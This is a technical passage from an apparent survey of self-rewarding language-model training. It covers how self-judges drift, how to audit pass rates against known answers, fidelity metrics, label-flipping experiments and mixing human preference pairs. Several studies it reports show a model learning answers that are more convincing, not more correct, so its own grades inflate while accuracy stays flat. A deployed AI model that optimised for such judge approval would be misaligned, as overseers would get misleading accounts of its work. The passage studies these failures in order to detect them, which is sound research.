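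A judge that compares answers in pairs may change its preference when their order is swapped. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, counted such cases as ties. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Gemma model to argue about moral dilemmas, with the model judging its own arguments. They then tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of human-rated arguments, showing it each pair in both orders. On pairs where its preference was consistent both before and after training, it agreed with the human ratings 82.4% of the time before and 82.2% after. But the share of pairs without a consistent preference rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. About a fifth fewer pairs could therefore provide a label, which a test of accuracy alone would have missed.

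When a judge gives two answers the same score, they may be equally good, or the scale may be too coarse to separate them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 values and tied on 66.5% of pairs, while the reference scores tied on 16.1%. On 3,662 tied pairs where the reference scores differed, GPT-5 nearly always picked a winner when it compared the two answers directly, and its accuracy was 78.5%.

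A useful follow-up is therefore to have the judge compare a sample of tied pairs directly, in both orders. If its preferences stay the same when the order is swapped, the answers differ in ways the scale doesn't capture. If they flip, either the answers are too close or the judge is too weak, and testing it on pairs with an obvious winner can help to tell which. On pairs where people's preferences were strongest, the small Gemma judge still flipped 22.7% of the time before training, compared with 2.6% for a larger Gemma model.

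The score distribution shows whether ties come from scores bunching at one value. A rising average score can mean either that the answers have improved or that the judge has become more lenient. Developers can tell which by having each new judge regrade a fixed set of old answers, as Wu and colleagues did.

A wide spread of scores can also mislead. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores was between prompts, and that variance doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5's correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 over all answers but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest out of four gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. Those answers came from three set-ups, including a much larger model. The answers in a self-rewarding loop all come from one model, so they probably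 differ less and are harder to rank.

Stable preferences don't show that a judge is right. After training, reversing the order of the options changed 6.6% of the Gemma model's verdicts on ambiguous moral dilemmas, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

### Length and diversity

If chosen answers are consistently longer than rejected ones, the judge may be rewarding length. Researchers should also track the average length of all answers from round to round, along with the win rate on an outside benchmark, both with and without a correction for length. The raw win rate can rise while the corrected rate falls. When Wang and colleagues used Auto-J 13B as the judge, the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.1% to 28.9% in the fourth round, while the length-corrected rate fell from 21.4% to 19.6%.

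Counting identical answers is a poor test of diversity because answers can have the same content without matching word for word. Wu and colleagues filtered out exact duplicates in each round and typically removed no more than 50 of 35,000 answers. Better measures are how often the candidates reach the same conclusion, how much text they share, or how similar the model's internal representations of them are. These measures don't show whether growing similarity is bad. For example, four candidates may be similar because they all solve a mathematics problem correctly, although they still provide nothing to train on.

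### The quality gap under a fixed outside grader

For this check, a developer draws a sample of preference pairs from each round, hides the labels and has an outside grader score both answers. The grader can be a person or another language model, but the developer has to use the same grader and instructions in every round. Otherwise, a change in the gap between the scores could come from the grader.

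The sample gives the average quality gap between the paired answers and the share of pairs in which the outside grader also prefers the chosen answer. If the gap shrinks but agreement stays high, the answers are becoming alike and the labels are still mostly right. Agreement near 50% means the labels are close to random. Agreement below 50% in an identifiable group of pairs, such as those where the longer answer won, points to a bias that could make the model worse.

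A small sample can't settle whether the judge still labels pairs better than chance. If label accuracy is 56%, as in the earlier worked example, the sample needs about 270 pairs before a 95% confidence interval excludes 50%.

The same grader should also compare the new model's answers with those of the previous model and the starting model. The new answers will be no better than the previous model's if training has stalled, and worse if the model is degrading. The quality gap can't be used to tell these apart because it is measured between two answers from the same model.

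The main weakness of the check is that an outside grader may make the same mistakes as the judge, especially if it is another language model. Questions with known answers avoid this problem.

### Discrimination and the pass rate

Suppose a judge accepts or rejects answers to questions whose correct answers are known. Let $t$ be the share of right answers it accepts and $f$ the share of wrong answers it accepts. Its discrimination is $t - f$. This is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, whether it accepts nearly everything or almost nothing.

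The test should use answers from the current model, because those are the ones that matter for the next round. Wu and colleagues tested their judge on 580 answers that people had written and ranked, and also on answers from the starting model, because these were closer to what the judge would grade in training. Neither set contained the newest answers.

The two error rates determine how far a judge's pass rate (the share of answers it accepts) is from the model's accuracy. If the model answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly, the judge accepts $t$ of those answers and $f$ of the others:

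$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives

$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t) \;\le\; 1-a$$

The first term on the right is the wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second is the right answers that it rejects. The difference is largest when the judge accepts every answer, which gives the bound $1-a$. As long as $a$ is the current accuracy, this bound follows from the fact that a pass rate can't exceed 100%, although *More Convincing, Not More Correct* presents it as a falsifiable prediction. The bound is still useful because it shows that a judge has more room to overstate the accuracy of a weaker model. The overstatement can be at most 10 percentage points for a model that is right 90% of the time, but up to 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time.

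If $t$ and $f$ are known, rearranging the first equation recovers the accuracy:

$$a = \frac{p - f}{t - f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which comes from medical statistics, and derives confidence intervals for it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the same formula applies to win rates. The formula divides by the judge's discrimination, so the correction becomes unstable as discrimination approaches zero. A one-point error in the pass rate shifts the estimated accuracy by 1.7 points at a discrimination of 0.6, and by 17 points at 0.06. At zero, the pass rate equals $f$ whatever the accuracy is, so the accuracy can't be recovered even with more grading.

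Estimating $t$ and $f$ requires labelled answers. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the judge accepts 90% of right answers ($t$) and 30% of wrong ones ($f$), and its pass rate is 30%. About 200 human-labelled answers are then enough for a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points. A self-rewarding loop needs fresh labels in later rounds, because training can change both rates.

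The judge's accuracy doesn't always get worse. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a loop in which the model judges individual steps of mathematical solutions. Its judging ability tended to improve along with its mathematics from the first model to the fourth, even though the later rounds added no judging examples.

### The hidden-answer audit

*More Convincing, Not More Correct*, by Chenyu Zhou, applies this test to a self-rewarding loop. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions from GSM8K and judged them. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Zhou used correct answers only to audit the model and its judge on separate test questions, never in prompts or training. The main audit covered Qwen3-4B on all 1,319 test questions, with three random seeds.

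| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Accuracy | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Discrimination | 0.313 | 0.059 |

The first two rows are averages over the seeds. The other two rows come from the seed with the mildest result. Discrimination collapsed in all three seeds.

The loop's own grades thus rose sharply although the model answered no more questions correctly. The formula reproduces the starting pass rate. The judge accepted 96.4% of right answers and 65.1% of wrong ones, and 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 is 0.716. Outdated error rates, however, can make the accuracy estimate badly wrong. A developer who corrected the final pass rate with the values of $t$ and $f$ from before training would estimate the accuracy at about 92%, when it was 20%.

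Simpler checks would have given only partial warning. If the judge's verdicts on four answers were independent, the share of tied prompts would have risen from about 27% to 77%, but a tie rate can't distinguish a model that is nearly always right from one that is nearly always wrong. Checking answer length would not have helped, because the wrong answers the judge accepted were shorter on average after training than before. Those accepted after training were neatly set out but contained arithmetic errors.

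To find out whether the judge or the answers had changed, Zhou had the original judge grade the new answers. On a subset of 128 questions, it accepted 89% of the wrong ones, up from 65% before training, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. In Meta-Rewarding, by contrast, the judge became more generous towards a fixed set of answers.

A control run used an exact match to the correct answer as the reward instead of the judge's verdict, with otherwise identical training. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the difference between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. In the matching run that used the judge's verdict, the pass rate rose by 14 points with no gain in accuracy. The inflated pass rate therefore came from the judge's labels, not from DPO itself.

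The new wrong answers also convinced judges that had played no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Discrimination, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 0.270 → 0.082 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 0.207 → 0.051 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 0.360 → 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 0.377 → 0.165 |

Any of these models would have been a poor outside grader for this loop. Combining Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma worked little better, since 55% of the wrong answers were accepted by all three. Yet Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the questions, and it rejected nearly all the wrong answers when it had to answer the question itself first.

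The size of the effect depended on an artificial restriction. Zhou kept the model's accuracy low by suppressing its reasoning, allowing it to return only a final answer and a brief explanation in a fixed format. When the model could reason at length, its accuracy on a related set of questions was 83.6%, and the pass rate exceeded it by only 8.6 points after training, though this result comes from a single seed. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy on which the model started at 89.3%, the pass rate ended 4.1 points below accuracy. Inflation is thus a concern mainly for models working near the limit of their ability.

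The pass rate didn't always rise, even when the model's accuracy was low. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, which answered 24% of the questions correctly, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with three seeds and did not rise with the other two. A single run without a rise is therefore weak evidence that a training recipe is safe.

Developers can test for this weakness before training by letting the judge choose among many answers. In a test on programming problems with full reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs per problem and judged them itself. With one program per problem, the share it judged correct exceeded the share that worked by 20 percentage points. When it chose its favourite of the 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

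### Self-reward fidelity

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, propose a single measure of whether a model can grade its own current answers. Self-reward fidelity is the average agreement between the model's grades $r$ and a trusted outside grader's grades $o$, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - |o(x,y) - r(x,y)|\,\big]$$

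The average is over answers that the current model writes. If both graders only accept or reject, fidelity is the share of answers on which they agree. In the notation used for discrimination, with $a$ now the share of answers that the outside grader accepts,

$$F = a\,t + (1-a)(1-f)$$

Fidelity therefore depends on how good the answers are as well as on the judge. A judge that accepts everything has $t = f = 1$, so its discrimination is zero, but its fidelity equals $a$, which is 90% if 90% of the answers are good. Fidelity can also stay high while the answers deteriorate, as long as the judge correctly rejects the bad ones. A report should give $t$ and $f$ alongside fidelity.

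Measuring fidelity takes relatively few labels. Zhu and colleagues compared a run with 91.1% fidelity to a damaged run with 74.4%. Their estimates from only 32 labelled answers had standard deviations of 3.0 and 4.3 points, respectively, which were small enough to tell the runs apart. Independent random samples of that size should vary more, with standard deviations of about 5 and 8 points, so the 256 labels they also tried are a safer choice.

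### How much error a loop can tolerate

To see how fidelity affects training, Zhu and colleagues flipped some of the labels that Llama 3.1 8B gave its own answers. The model wrote five answers to each safety-related prompt and labeled each one safe or unsafe. GPT-5 was the trusted grader, and answer quality was the share of answers it rated safe. Answer quality began at 89.9%, and the model's fidelity began at 84.8%.

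Without any flipping, quality rose to 92.2% over three rounds, and fidelity rose from 84.8% to 91.1%. Correcting some of the model's wrong labels raised quality further, to as much as 95.6%. The group then flipped a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels that had agreed with GPT-5, which lowered the initial fidelity to $84.8\% \times (1-\varepsilon)$. Flipping 5%, 10% and 15% of those labels gave initial fidelities of 80.6%, 76.3% and 72.1%. After three rounds, quality had risen 0.3 points with 5% flipped and fallen 13.3 points with 15% flipped. At an initial fidelity of 17.0%, quality fell to 11.6%.

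Wrong labels would harm a model even if its judge never changed. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran a control in which two runs of the loop shared the same first round, including its flipped labels. From the second round on, one run used the current model as its judge and the other used a frozen copy of the original model. Neither run had any more flipped labels, and both kept training on fresh answers.

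| Initial fidelity | Change in quality in round 1 | Rounds 2 and 3, live judge | Rounds 2 and 3, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

The figures for round 1 are the total change minus the later change. A good first round does not guarantee good later rounds, because quality rose at first in two of the runs that then declined. With the live judge, most of the damage in all four runs came after the flipping had stopped. With the frozen judge, quality hardly fell after the first round, except at the lowest fidelity, where it fell another 6 points. The first round must therefore have damaged the model's judging, and the damaged judge then supplied the labels for the next rounds.

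This fits the earlier argument that random label errors alone tend to stall a loop. When most answers are safe, a judge with 72.1% fidelity can be wrong about most of the answers it rejects. If it errs equally often on safe and unsafe answers, about 78% of its rejected answers are actually safe, so most pairs provide little information about safety. Even so, training on such labels for one round lowered the score by only half a point.

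The exact thresholds are less certain. At an initial fidelity of 67.8%, the live judge's later loss was 9.2 points, less than at 72.1%, which suggests considerable random variation between runs. The threshold also depends on the model and the task. Llama 3.2 3B improved consistently only after correcting some of its labels raised fidelity to about 80%, and even then for only one or two rounds. Zhou's error rates imply a still lower fidelity, about 48% before training and 27% after, but accuracy on GSM8K, which had much less room to fall, barely changed.

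Letting the judge change helps a little when it starts out reliable, but can do great harm when it doesn't. With no flipped labels, Llama 3.1 8B reached 92.2% with the live judge and 91.5% with the frozen one. Its fidelity improved by more than 6 points with the live judge and did not improve with the frozen one.

### A collapse without flipped labels

The DPO loop also collapsed on Llama 3.2 3B, although nobody had tampered with its labels or prompts. Over three rounds, answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% and fidelity from 71.8% to 44.4%. Wang and colleagues did not see this kind of degradation in their four rounds with general chat prompts. The other three models that Zhu and colleagues trained on the safety task remained stable or improved. In further experiments, manipulating only the training prompts could make stronger models collapse too, sometimes while fidelity stayed fairly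 high.

At the start, the 3B model's judge erred mainly by rejecting safe answers. It disagreed with GPT-5 on 28.2% of answers, but GPT-5 considered only 11.4% unsafe. Even if the judge had accepted all the unsafe answers, at least 16.8% of all answers must have been safe ones that it rejected. Measuring both error rates would have revealed this problem, which a check for inflated scores alone would have missed.

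### Why answer training can damage the judge

The judge and the policy share their parameters, so each training step on answers can also change how the model judges. Let $\mathcal{L}_J$ be a loss that falls as the model's verdicts move closer to those of the trusted grader, and let $g_J$ be its gradient. Let $\tilde g$ be the gradient for training the answers on the model's own, partly wrong labels. After one small gradient step of size $\eta$,

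$$\mathcal{L}_J(\theta - \eta\,\tilde g) \;\approx\; \mathcal{L}_J(\theta) - \eta\,\langle g_J, \tilde g\rangle$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their inner product is positive and training on answers also improves the judging. Zhu and colleagues found that this was generally true when the answer labels came from the trusted grader. If wrong labels turn $\tilde g$ far enough to make the inner product negative, the same step makes the judging worse. Specifically, if the inner product is at most $-\gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$, the judging loss must rise for any step size below $2\gamma/(K\|\tilde g\|^2)$, where $K$ limits how quickly $g_J$ can change. Their proposed defence relies on the same reasoning and weakens the part of each update that would change the model's verdicts.

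The argument covers only a single step. It assumes that the inner product has become negative and does not show how many wrong labels that takes. It also measures the judging loss on a fixed set of answers, but training changes the answers the judge has to grade. A proof of collapse would have to show that the loss of fidelity in one round leads to worse gradients in the next, which Zhu and colleagues leave to future work. The evidence that the damage builds up over several rounds comes from the frozen-judge control.

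## Mixing in human preference pairs

A failing self-rewarding loop has plenty of answers but too few trustworthy labels, so an obvious remedy is to add human labels. The problems these labels can fix depend on where they are used in training. Developers usually add them to the policy's loss, which strengthens the policy's training signal but doesn't teach the judge to grade.

### Where a human label can go

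In the egg example, the judge preferred Answer A (twelve minutes) and the cook preferred Answer B (six minutes). A developer can use the cook's verdict in three ways.

| Use | What the model trains on | What it corrects directly |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed pair | the question, with B as chosen and A as rejected | which answers the policy writes |
| Labelled judgement | the marking scheme, the question and A, with the cook's grade of 2 as the target | how the judge grades |
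| Test item | nothing | nothing, but it can reveal faults in the policy or the judge |

A label that has been used for training is no longer any good for testing.

Training on a replayed pair changes $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of an answer given the question. When the same network acts as judge, it uses a different probability, that of a grade given the marking scheme, the question and an answer. The DPO loss contains no grade, so no term in it directly lowers the grade for A. The model may stop recommending twelve minutes and still give 4 out of 5 to an answer that recommends it.

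The pair can still affect the judge indirectly through the shared parameters. Let $g_J$ be the gradient of the judging loss, as before, and let $g_S$ and $g_H$ be the gradients from self-labelled and human-labelled pairs. If human pairs have a share $\alpha$ in the loss, one small step of size $\eta$ changes the judging loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\big[(1-\alpha)\,\langle g_J, g_S\rangle + \alpha\,\langle g_J, g_H\rangle\big]$$

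Suppose the self-labelled pairs harm the judge, with an inner product of −1, and the human pairs help it, with an inner product of 3. The judge then improves only if $\alpha$ is above one quarter. Zhu and colleagues found that answer training with trusted labels generally helped the judging, but their labels were for the model's current answers, and old pairs of other models' answers may help less.

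The two main studies of this remedy are *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and *Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Both scored each answer by its implicit reward $\beta\,h(y)$, the term for that answer inside the DPO loss, instead of using a prompted judge. In these loops, a human pair in the policy's loss also trains the grader, because the loss raises the same quantity that the next round uses as a grade. The remedy therefore looks more direct in these studies than it would be with a prompted judge.

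### The mixed loss

The usual formula is a weighted average of two DPO losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{human}}$$

The first term is the average loss over pairs that the model labelled, and the second is the average over pairs that people labelled. A developer can either weight the two terms or draw a fraction $\alpha$ of each batch from the human pairs, and both methods give the same expected gradient.

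Suppose that a fraction $a_S$ of the self-labels and a fraction $a_H$ of the human labels are correct. Suppose also, as in the earlier calculation, that every pair has a gradient of the same size and direction, reversed if its label is wrong. The average signal (1 = all labels correct) is then

$$(1-\alpha)(2a_S - 1) + \alpha(2a_H - 1)$$

The self-labels in the earlier example are 56% accurate, so the signal without human pairs is 0.12. If the human labels are 75% accurate, their signal is 0.50. Giving them a quarter of the loss raises the average signal to 0.75 × 0.12 + 0.25 × 0.50, or about 0.22, with more than half of that coming from the human pairs.

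| Share of human pairs | Self-labels 92% accurate | Self-labels 56% accurate | Self-labels 39% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.84 | 0.12 | −0.21 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.16 | −0.14 |
| 25% | 0.76 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The middle column shows the collapsing loop. The 92% column represents a healthy early round, in which noisy human labels dilute better ones. The 39% column comes from the earlier example of a judge that favours length, applied to pairs in which the longer answer was worse. It takes a human share of about 30% to stop the average step on those pairs from going the wrong way, and only if the human pairs also include cases in which the longer answer was worse. Human pairs in which the longer answer was better won't correct a preference for length, however many are added.

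Human labels therefore don't have to be very accurate to help a loop whose own labels are nearly random. This partly answers the objection that people disagree and make mistakes, but the objection is much stronger for a loop that still works.

The assumption of equal, aligned gradients is harder to defend. The old human pairs compare answers that the current policy might never write. If such a pair contributes only half as much in the useful direction as a fresh one, a mix with one quarter human pairs raises the signal to about 0.16 instead of 0.22. In this example, replacing a self-labelled pair with a human pair weakens the signal if the human pair contributes less than about a quarter as much as a fresh one.

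### Setting the share, the schedule and the prompts

The table suggests starting with few or no human pairs and raising their share as the measured accuracy of the self-labels falls. A developer who pools the two sets gets a similar increase by accident when self-labelled pairs are lost to ties. With 1,250 human pairs and 3,750 self-labelled ones, the human share is 25%. If ties remove half of the self-labelled pairs, it rises to 40%. Reports should state the actual share in each round, because a change in the share could explain a change in results.

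Replaying the same pairs in every round can be a problem because the policy may keep training at full weight on pairs it has already learned. Within a round, DPO reduces the weight of a pair once the policy has learned it. But many loops start each round with the latest model as the new reference, which resets the implicit reward margin to zero and restores the pair's full weight. At $\beta = 0.1$, raising the margin to 2 in each of four rounds would widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses by 80 in total. A developer could avoid the reset by measuring the human pairs' margins against the original reference model, and would need to compute that model's log-probabilities only once because the pairs never change. Chen and colleagues did not try this.

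Fresh labels on the current policy's answers avoid both the repetition and the mismatch. Chen and colleagues argue for training on current answers with a simple example. Suppose the policy writes some bad answer with probability 0.8, and this answer appears nowhere in the old data. Learning the old pairs, however well, need not lower that probability, and while it stays at 0.8, the best answer can have a probability of at most 0.2. Samples from the current policy would soon include the bad answer, and a person could reject it.

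The drawback of human preference data is that money, time and the annotators' own knowledge limit its collection, as Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) note in *UltraFeedback*. They list some large public sets, including 118,263 pairs from Anthropic, but the answers in that set average only about 95 tokens. A current policy that writes much longer answers would learn partly about length and style from such pairs.

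The choice of prompts determines which faults human labels can correct. Prompts on which all candidates tied are good ones to send to people, because the loop gets no preference pair from them. If the candidates are equally good, a forced choice between them would be close to random, so annotators need to be able to declare a tie. Prompts from areas that the loop neglects are also worth including. The model that Kim and colleagues trained improved on MT-Bench overall but got worse at its mathematics questions, and more comparisons on general chat prompts would probably not have fixed that.

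Human labels might help more in training the judge than in the policy's loss. In the example, using human labels for a quarter of the pairs had the same effect as raising the accuracy of the self-labels from 56% to 61%. If the same labels, used to train the judge, improve its accuracy on current answers by more than five points, they help more there. That seems achievable, given that 1,630 judging examples raised the agreement of Yuan and colleagues' judge with human rankings by 13.6 points. But that judge had no previous training in the task, and it was tested on answers written by people.

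### Replaying preference pairs in DICE

Chen and colleagues applied their method, DICE, to two models already trained with DPO, Zephyr 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B. In each round, the current model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards formed a pair. The group subtracted a length penalty from the rewards, set so that chosen and rejected answers would be about equally long on average. They then mixed these pairs with old ones from the data used in the models' original DPO training. Every round used 9,600 pairs whatever the mix, so the old pairs replaced self-labelled ones, and any gain from mixing can't be explained simply by a larger number of pairs.

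The replayed pairs come from UltraFeedback, which Cui and colleagues labelled with a model, although the group describes them as human preference data. Cui and colleagues collected answers to about 64,000 prompts, using four models from a pool of 17 for each prompt, and had GPT-4 grade the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A reward model trained only on these grades agreed with people on an average of 66.8% of pairs from four human-labelled datasets. The grades are therefore related to human preferences but can't replace human labels. DICE tests the effect of replaying pairs labelled by a stronger model in the loop.

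The table gives the better of two rounds for each share of replayed pairs. AlpacaEval 2 win rates are corrected for length.

| Share of replayed pairs | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.88 | 17.6 | 26.93 | 39.1 |
| 10% | not tested | not tested | 27.55 | 39.1 |
| 25% | 17.87 | 16.1 | 24.78 | 33.3 |
| 50% | 20.71 | 18.4 | 23.59 | 32.2 |
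| 75% | 16.90 | 14.9 | 22.57 | 27.4 |
| 100% | 13.40 | 13.0 | 22.50 | 24.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a stronger model needs less replay because its own data are better, which fits the arithmetic of the mixed loss. They also conclude that an intermediate share of replayed data works best, but the evidence for this is weak. On Llama 3, the best mix gained 0.6 points on one benchmark and nothing on the other. On Zephyr, it gained 1.8 and 0.8 points, and the confidence intervals on Arena-Hard overlap. Zephyr's results also go down, up and down again as the share rises, which looks more like variation between training runs than a smooth optimum. The evidence that too much replay is harmful is much clearer, especially on Llama 3.

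On Zephyr, any benefit from replay appeared mainly in the second round. After one round, the run with half its pairs replayed had a win rate of 19.03%, compared with 18.88% for the run without replay. In the second round, the run with replay rose to 20.71%, while the run without it did not improve.

Another comparison on Zephyr tests replay more directly against a biased grader. Without the length penalty, the grader chose answers that were on average 1,031 characters longer than those it rejected. Replaying half the pairs raised the first-round win rate from 13.32% to 15.92%, a far bigger gain than it gave with the penalty in place. But the penalty alone, which corrects the grades directly, raised the win rate to 18.88%. Replay also didn't stop the model's answers from growing long. They averaged 2,570 characters without replay and 2,600 with it.

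Replay did not keep the loop going either. The next table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by round. The prompted judge used the same five-point scheme as Yuan and colleagues and no replay.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, half replayed | 12.69 | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 |
| Zephyr, only replayed pairs | 12.69 | 13.40 | 4.58 | not run |
| Zephyr, prompted judge | 12.69 | 15.36 | 14.14 | 13.95 |
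| Llama 3, a tenth replayed | 18.20 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 |
| Llama 3, only replayed pairs | 18.20 | 22.29 | 22.50 | not run |
| Llama 3, prompted judge | 18.20 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 |

Both mixed runs lost most of their gains in the third round. This counts as degradation by the definition used here, and it happened even though every batch contained replayed pairs. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in each round contributed to the loss. They did not run a third round without replay, so replay may have reduced the loss.

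When trained only on replayed pairs, a small fixed set, Zephyr fell far below its starting point in the second round. Keeping the original reference model instead of resetting it gave almost the same result, 4.96%, so the reset can't be the main cause. Chen and colleagues blame stale data and overfitting, which seems plausible because the model had already trained on these pairs before the experiment.

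### Starting from a few labels

Kim and colleagues used labelled pairs only once, before the loop began. They trained a supervised fine-tuned 7B Mistral model with DPO on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, about 3.3% of the dataset. The model then labelled its own answers over three rounds, with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts and two answers to each. The training also softened the labels the model was least sure of. The seed labels, which the paper calls human, came from GPT-4, as did the replayed pairs in DICE.

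The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 7.6% for the starting model to 9.0% after DPO on the seed pairs and 15.4% after the three rounds. A model from the same family trained on all the UltraFeedback labels reached 11.8%. The loop had the advantage of training on the model's own answers, whereas the other model trained on answers written by various models, so the gap between them doesn't reflect the labels alone.

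The group also varied the number of seed pairs.

| Seed pairs | DPO on the seed pairs only | After two rounds of the loop | Gain from the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 500 | 7.85% | 10.36% | 2.5 points |
| about 1,000 | 7.68% | 12.36% | 4.7 points |
| 2,000 | 9.03% | 16.23% | 7.2 points |
| about 6,000 | 11.37% | 18.52% | 7.2 points |

Going from 500 to 2,000 seed pairs improved the model by only 1.2 points before the loop but by 5.9 points after it, presumably because the extra labels improved the grader as well as the policy. Tripling the number to 6,000 added 2.3 points to the final result but did not increase the gain from the loop. These differences are approximate, since three random draws of 2,000 pairs gave final win rates of 16.2%, 13.8% and 16.4%.

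A loop with no seed pairs also improved, from 10.1% to 11.6%. It started from a different version of Mistral that already followed instructions, so the smaller gain can't be attributed to the missing labels alone. Even with the original 2,000 seed pairs, the length-corrected win rate fell from 16.2% after two rounds to 15.4% after three, while the raw win rate kept rising. By the second round, the answers were three times as long as the starting model's.

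In one of the comparison runs, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the starting model on the 2,000 seed pairs to pick the better of two answers, then used it to label the pairs for the loop. In the second round, they compared this judge with one that started from the latest policy and trained on the same seed judgements. The second judge gave a slightly better policy, with a raw win rate of 10.1% against 8.5% and a length-corrected rate of 9.7% against 9.5%. The raw difference amounts to 13 of AlpacaEval's 805 comparisons and could be chance. Both judges had trained on the seed labels, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether retraining a judge on human labels protects it from decline.

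More human data in the grader did not guarantee a better policy. Kim and colleagues also ran the loop with PairRM, a reward model trained on about 500,000 comparisons, many of them from people. It did about as well as the implicit reward in the first round but fell behind in the second. When both graders labelled answers from the same first-round model, the length-corrected win rates were 13.6% with PairRM and 15.1% with the implicit reward. Kim and colleagues think the policy's answers had moved away from the kind PairRM was trained to compare. If so, human labels can go out of date in a grader as well as in the policy's loss.

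### Outside answers on the chosen side only

Developers who have good answers but no human comparisons can pair each answer with one from the current policy and label the outside answer as chosen. SPIN, a self-play method, works this way. Wang and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, along with a variant, SPIN-Fair, in which the rejected answer was the one the model graded lowest among its own candidates.

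| After four rounds | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.73% | 5.96% | 6.3% | 4.81 |
| SPIN | 8.93% | 6.83% | 4.7% | 5.11 |
| SPIN-Fair | 9.82% | 7.20% | 4.7% | 5.09 |
| Self-rewarding loop | 19.92% | 19.69% | 8.8% | 5.66 |

Neither version did much better than the model it started from, and both did worse on Arena-Hard. SPIN's length-corrected win rate fell from 5.6% after the first round to 5.0% after the third. The ordinary self-rewarding loop did far better, even though the quality gap in its pairs was shrinking.

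Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed quality of the chosen answers, which limits how far the policy can improve. The way the pairs are built may matter as much. Every chosen answer comes from outside and every rejected one from the policy, so the policy can reduce its loss by learning the outside answers' style, even if that style is unrelated to quality. In an ordinary preference pair, both answers come from the same kind of source, so their origin doesn't indicate which one was chosen.

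The comparison shows a risk in one way of using outside answers, but it isn't evidence against human preference pairs, because nobody had judged which answer in a SPIN pair was better. Most of the outside answers probably weren't written by humans either. The group drew them from a pool of 5,000 Open Assistant examples and 25,000 top-scoring examples from UltraFeedback, whose answers all came from models.

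### Leniency remains untested

None of these studies isolates the effect of human preference pairs on leniency. DICE and Spread Preference Annotation grade by implicit reward, which has no maximum for scores to cluster near, and the labels they add came from GPT-4. SPIN uses outside answers without any outside comparisons between answers. GPT-4 models also judged the AlpacaEval results in DICE and Spread Preference Annotation, so some of the measured benefit could come from a closer match to GPT-4's preferences. This concern applies less to DICE's Arena-Hard results, which a Mistral model judged.

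A proper test would need a prompted judge known to be lenient and four runs with the same number of training pairs. The first run would use only self-labelled pairs, and the second would replace a share of them with human-labelled pairs. The third would use the same human-labelled pairs with shuffled labels, to separate the effect of the labels from that of seeing different answers. The fourth would use the same human labels to retrain the judge. After each round, the judge in each run would grade a fixed set of old answers and a fresh set from the current policy. If adding human-labelled pairs to the policy's loss corrected the judge's leniency, the judge in the second run would become stricter on the bad answers in both sets, and the judges in the first and third would not.

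### Theory of retraining with a share of real data

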